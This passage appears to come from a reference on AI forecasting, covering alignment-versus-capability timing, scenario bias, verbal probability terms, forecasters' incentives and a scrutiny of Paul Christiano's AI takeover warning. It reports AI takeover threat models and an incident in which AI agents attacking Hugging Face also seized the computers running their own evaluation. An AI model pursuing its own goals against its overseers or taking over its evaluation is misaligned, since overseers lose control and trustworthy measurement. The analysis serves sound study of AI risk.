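| 0.8 | 17% | 6% |

A positive correlation means that if superhuman AI arrives early, alignment tends to be ready early too. Research assistants that help with both would have this effect, as would alignment problems that delay capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, describes how the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, partly to strengthen alignment training. The correlation could also be negative if competition makes companies build superhuman AI sooner and neglect alignment,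 so that alignment is ready later.

A positive correlation means that fast AI progress usually brings fast alignment progress, but here it makes alignment less likely to be ready in time, because alignment is behind on average. When the two dates move together, the gap stays close to 3 years, and alignment has less chance of getting ahead by luck. If alignment were ahead on average, a positive correlation would help it stay ahead.

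Greater uncertainty about when alignment will be ready has the opposite effect. If the standard deviation of the forecaster's date for alignment is 10 years instead of 5, the chance that alignment comes first rises from 30% to 39%, although she has learned nothing encouraging. Two people could therefore agree on the average dates and disagree about the risk only because one is more confident.

The normal curves are also crude. The curve for superhuman AI, centered on the start of 2029, puts about 24% of its probability before November 2026, and the alignment curve puts about 15% there, even though neither had happened by then. Excluding the cases in which either happens before that date lowers the chance that alignment comes first from 30% to about 26%.

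Companies could wait until alignment is ready before building or using the AI, so a 70% chance that AI comes first doesn't mean a 70% chance of disaster. In the original example, though, the median wait when AI comes first is about five years, and a six-month pause would be long enough in only about 4% of those cases.

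## How much should a vivid scenario or a claim without numbers count?

Most people come across AI forecasts as stories, such as *AI 2027*, or as expert warnings that something terrible could happen soon, rather than as probability distributions. Detail can make a story seem more likely than it is, and a warning without numbers can mean almost anything.

### Why detail lowers probability

Each step a writer adds to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the whole scenario to be more likely than not, each step would need a chance of more than 93%.

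People often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension could happen with or without an invasion. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

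Tversky and Kahneman published the Istanbul result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), along with a better-known problem about Linda, a woman who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. When they asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. But that can't explain the Istanbul result, because nobody there saw both versions.

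People make this mistake less often when they count cases. When respondents estimated percentages in another of the paper's problems, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they estimated how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly picture 100 possible futures and estimate how many include China stealing a leading model in early 2027.

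Working through scenarios can also distort experts' judgement. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades, describes exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan. Participants judged broad outcomes, such as whether Canada would break up, and worked through detailed scenarios for how each might happen. They then raised their probabilities for so many outcomes that the totals went well above 100%. The effect was greater among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory, although foxes were otherwise the better forecasters.

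Breaking an outcome into parts can make it seem more likely, even without a story. In a 1994 study, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen American's death. One group gave natural causes a 58% chance. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

Someone who has just finished *AI 2027* has imagined one future in detail, and may have given little or no thought to a future in which AI progress stalls in 2028. She can partly correct for this by imagining the alternative just as carefully and making her probabilities add up to 100%. If she puts the chance of superintelligence by a certain date at 50% and the chance against it at 75%, the total is 125%, and rescaling gives 40% and 60%.

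But multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also produce a number that is much too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, by listing six stages of the campaign and assuming a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first three stages has probably shown strengths that will help him in the rest, so Silver should have given the later stages higher chances than the early ones.

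An event can also happen in ways that a story leaves out. Suppose that only five of the ten steps in a scenario are necessary for its version of superintelligence. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Suppose also that if any of them fails, there is still a 20% chance of superintelligence by some other route. The overall chance is then 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 46%, even though the complete story has only an 11% chance. The conjunction argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that events will follow *AI 2027* closely, but a much weaker reason to doubt its main claim, because AI could take over AI research in 2027 even if China steals nothing.

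### What scenarios are good for

A scenario can be worth writing even if it almost certainly won't come true, partly because it forces its writers to make decisions they could avoid by giving only a date. Someone who predicts superintelligence before alignment is ready doesn't have to explain what an AI company's staff would do if they found signs of sabotage. *AI 2027* does explain this, and readers can disagree with its answer. Detailed scenarios also include predictions about the near future, so people could start grading *AI 2027* within months.

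Scenarios also help with planning, because people should prepare for some unlikely events. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, would cost $100 million, and could be prevented for $2 million, prevention is worth the money even though it will be unnecessary 95% of the time. A planner needs a rough probability and a good idea of what would happen, but the scenario doesn't have to be the most likely one.

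Some groups therefore publish sets of scenarios without saying which is most likely. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked on such a set from August 2024 to April 2025. Its researchers started with 25 factors that could affect the future of AI and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They went through pairs and triplets of answers, threw out combinations they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures.

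Two of the nine questions are close to the subject of this report. One is whether AI can speed up the whole AI research and development process at least threefold. The other is whether anyone knows a method that reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work accurately. Because CFG separates these questions, readers can see that fast progress doesn't by itself mean alignment has failed. *AI 2027* combines the two in one story.

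CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive", and a reader can't work out probabilities by counting them. The researchers left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did this because they thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they thought such futures were unlikely. So if most of the scenarios in such a set end badly, that is only weak evidence about how likely a bad ending is.

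A set of ten futures without probabilities is also very hard to prove wrong, since something resembling one of them will probably happen. *AI 2027* is easier to prove wrong because it presents a single path as a best guess. Assigning probabilities to each of CFG's nine questions would combine the advantages of both approaches, because the questions are defined fairly precisely and forecasters could be scored on them.

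### How newspapers reported a delay

A drawback of publishing one vivid scenario is that people remember its date. After the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December 2025, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror published similar articles. The AI Futures Project replied with a list of the mistakes in the coverage.

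The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors were once confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. Several newspapers, including The Washington Post, also compared the authors' old modal year, 2027, with a different kind of number, the later date that the new model gave when every setting was at its median. The invented forecast in the first part of this reference has a mode of 2027 and a median in early 2030. A journalist who reported its mode one year and its median the next would announce a three-year delay even though the forecaster hadn't changed her mind.

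Reporters also mistook Lifland's results for those of Kokotajlo, who expected AI to progress faster. The model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default.

Both forecasters' medians for AGI had moved later since April 2025, but the newspapers were wrong about where they had started. The forecasters accept part of the blame because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. They also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. A team that puts a year in its title should probably expect people to treat that year as its forecast.

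### What does "likely" mean?

In a comment on that reply, a reader recommended that the forecasters look up "words of estimative probability". The phrase comes from Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the CIA's main intelligence estimates. In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent meant about a 65% chance. His colleagues had agreed on the wording, but when he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

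A published definition doesn't completely solve this problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90%, and defines other terms similarly. David Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, gave sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words.

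Expressing probabilities in vague words also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into categories based on common verbal expressions. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

If a forecaster is calibrated, replacing her probability *p* with another number *r* raises the expected Brier score (lower is better) by (*p* − *r*)². Suppose she calls a 5% risk "a real risk" and her reader takes this to mean 20%. Because she didn't give the number, the reader's expected score is 0.07 instead of 0.0475, an increase of almost half.

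Putting numbers on forecasts can also show that people disagree less than they seem to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, and expected a debate. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that society needed a plan in either case. Erdil also made predictions that people can check much sooner than 2040. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and use robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

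Sceptics can be as vague as people who raise alarms. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to perform to build a smarter one, because otherwise people would already have built it. Häggström objects that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever have good grounds to predict an invention before somebody knew how to make it.

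He is right that the argument can't rule out a date. Companies often train AI to do things that no programmer could write out step by step. Hattiangadi could still be right that the evidence for 2030 is weak. It would help to know whether "baseless" means that the chance is below 1% or that nobody should give a number at all.

A forecaster can give a range, such as "between 5% and 30%", which shows her uncertainty but still excludes 1% and 60%. This answers the best argument for using words instead of numbers, which is that a number can suggest more knowledge than she has.

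### Who makes forecasts, and who gains from them?

Employees of AI companies aren't a random sample of people who understand AI. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to join such a company than someone who thinks progress will soon stall. Employees may also own shares that are worth more if investors believe in fast progress. People who leave are also unrepresentative. If 50 of a company's 5,000 employees resign in alarm and give interviews, the public hears from them and not from the 4,950 who stayed.

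Companies can benefit from seeming to make fast progress, and Anthropic was about to go public when METR studied it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data. According to Sam McCandlish, the process began earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. So a finding of fast progress was predictable and possibly useful to the company. But evidence of dangerous acceleration could also bring regulation or frighten investors.

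In *The Reverent in the Right* (2026), Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes a harsher view of the whole field. He devoted a week of his blog to predictions of doom to mark Anthropic's share sale. He recommends older critics such as the writer Ted Chiang, who see fears of a godlike AI partly as a distraction from unease about corporate power. Recht thinks people should study AI's makers and their myths, and he dislikes treating a prediction that comes true as a sign of special insight.

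People can also profit from playing down the risk. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who became rich by selling the chips that AI companies use, dismissed a 10% risk figure from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks. Huang said the figure was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). No scientific model produces either Hinton's 10% or a much lower figure such as 0.1%, so the lack of a model isn't a reason to think the risk is low.

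Safety organizations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and professional sceptics have audiences who want to hear that the danger is hype. Almost everybody in the debate has some incentive, so having one doesn't show who is right. It is better to ask how much more likely somebody would be to make a statement if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress has doubled in speed, and that a company would announce this 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it weren't. The announcement should raise her probability only to 34%. If an independent evaluator would report the doubling 90% of the time when true and 30% of the time when false, its report should raise her probability from 30% to 56%.

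Statements usually deserve more weight when the speaker has to give something up to make them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, because keeping them then required a promise not to criticize the company. That is good evidence that he believes what he says, though he could still be wrong.

Forecasters also influence one another. In a 2011 experiment at ETH Zurich, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts such as the number of crimes in Switzerland, and let some of them see other people's answers before trying again. Those who did gave more similar answers and became more confident, but as a group they didn't become more accurate.

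Something similar could be happening with AI timelines. Hinton used to warn that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. In November 2026 he said he found the prospect "terrifying" after hearing lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks it might happen in the next 18 months. Freedom Bunker reports that Hinton planned to tell the leaders of the European Union's 27 countries. Christiano had changed his mind partly because of METR's report, and so had Lifland and his colleagues. A large part of the evidence is therefore one redacted report about one company, and a politician who hears from all of them might wrongly think that several experts have reached the same conclusion separately.

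### Checking Paul Christiano's warning

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method companies use to train chatbots. He runs the Alignment Research Center, advises the US government on AI and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. He gave three lectures in Toronto from 9 November, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a long interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), a week later. Christiano said he was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

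His warning attracted attention for its claim that there is "meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to twelve months. A reader can test this claim by asking what event he means, how likely he thinks it is and under what conditions, what public evidence supports it, how accurate his past forecasts have been, and what would count against it.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world as people do now. Even the US president would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. A takeover doesn't necessarily mean extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

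Christiano's definition is clearer than most such warnings. When Lifland wrote that he was worried humanity might no longer be in control "within 3-12 months", readers asked what he meant. One OpenAI employee quoted in thezvi complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Even Christiano's definition is easy to confuse with related claims. The title of Patel's interview is about AI that *can* overthrow a government, but an AI could have that ability without trying to use it. Hinton spoke only of AI getting smarter than people.

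**How likely?** Christiano gave several answers, most of them in words:

| Date | Event | Period | How likely | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Takeover | Three years | "High risk" | Allows for realistic policy responses |
| 9 November | Takeover | 6 to 12 months | "Meaningful risk" | None |
| 9 November | Takeover | None | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI as fast as they can |
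| 10 November | Takeover | 6 to 18 months | "Material risk" | None |
| 16 November | Takeover | One year | More like 10% than 1% | None |
| 16 November | Takeover | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them much |
| 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | About 1 in 3 | Nobody slows down |

(The 18-month version comes from BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).)

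Someone who heard only the lecture couldn't tell whether "meaningful" meant 2% or 30%. He was more precise in the interview, but "more like 10% than 1%" still covers a wide range. If he was thinking in ratios, anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%.

Christiano also implied a probability without stating it when he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If it also causes a quarter of the deaths that AI doesn't, his claim is true only if the listeners' lifetime risk of dying in an AI accident is above 20%.

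Christiano's figures are consistent with each other. If superintelligence has a 1 in 3 chance of arriving within a year, and half of those cases lead to a takeover in that year, the chance of a takeover is about 17%, which fits his "significantly more than 10%". The figures could still be wrong, and he says he has no quantitative model behind them and no similar past events to compare with.

Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies only if companies take the fastest and easiest path. He hopes the real probability is much lower because they won't. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, Paul Christiano* (2026), written for Italian readers, dropped this condition and described the risk today as comparable to a coin flip. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who introduced the published lectures, gave the condition at first but then spoke of driving the risk "down from 50%".

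Suppose the risk is 50% if companies go at full speed and 10% if they take serious precautions, and there is a 40% chance that they go at full speed. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. That would still be appalling, but it is about half the figure in the headlines.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that two recent public developments changed his view most: AI's results in mathematics and computer science research, and reports that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

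Christiano thinks that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and mathematicians can check the published proofs for themselves. He asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but companies are also investing far more in automating it. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't by itself support a figure of 1 in 3, because a computer can often verify a proof in minutes, while a new training method may need weeks of experiments.

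Outsiders can't check the Anthropic evidence nearly as well, because METR's report has redactions. Christiano also sits on the OpenAI committee that has the final say on releasing new models, so he may know things he can't discuss. That is a reason to take his alarm more seriously, but outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from private information.

Christiano's main example of how superintelligence could lead to takeover is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also took control of the computers running their own evaluation. He argues that the attack followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. But it lacked two major elements of such an attempt, since the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or seek complete control. Zvi, who mostly agrees with Christiano, suspects that many people doubt such an incident could escalate into something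 irreversible. He lists other ways it might end, such as the AI stopping once it gets its high score, or people noticing in time.

Wiblin calls Christiano one of the most calibrated people he has ever met, but that is a personal impression, not a forecasting score. Christiano says he is happy with many of his old predictions, and that his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress.

Christiano has made one public forecast that fits that description. In early 2022, in an exchange with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so Christiano's Brier penalty was about 0.85, about as bad as that of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament. In a 2023 interview, he told Patel there was a 15% chance that AI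 would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy, by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. His new forecast of a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year is clearly much more aggressive, although the milestone is different.

This record makes it hard to dismiss him as someone who always expects disaster next year. It also shows that he can be badly wrong about timing, and a forecaster who has underestimated the pace of progress for years may overcorrect.

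A year without a takeover would be very weak evidence against Christiano's 10% estimate, and a takeover would come too late for the evidence to be useful. Suppose a reader thinks Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 1% are equally credible. If there is no takeover by November 2027, her confidence in Christiano's figure should fall only from 50% to 48%.

His forecast for superintelligence is easier to test. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to his 1 in 3 and a sceptic's 2%. If nobody slows down and superintelligence hasn't arrived in a year, her credence in his figure should fall from 50% to about 40%. That is weak evidence against his forecast, because he thought superintelligence would probably take longer.

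Earlier signs would be more useful. McCandlish summarizes METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On Christiano's fast path, that should change within months, and progress in machine learning should start to surge as it did in mathematics in October. If outside evaluators find in mid-2027 that AI still can't make those contributions, or that Anthropic's pace has fallen towards its old trend, a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence by November will look far too high. Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. A growing gap between revenue growth and AI progress would suggest that the acceleration is mostly on tasks that are easy to measure.
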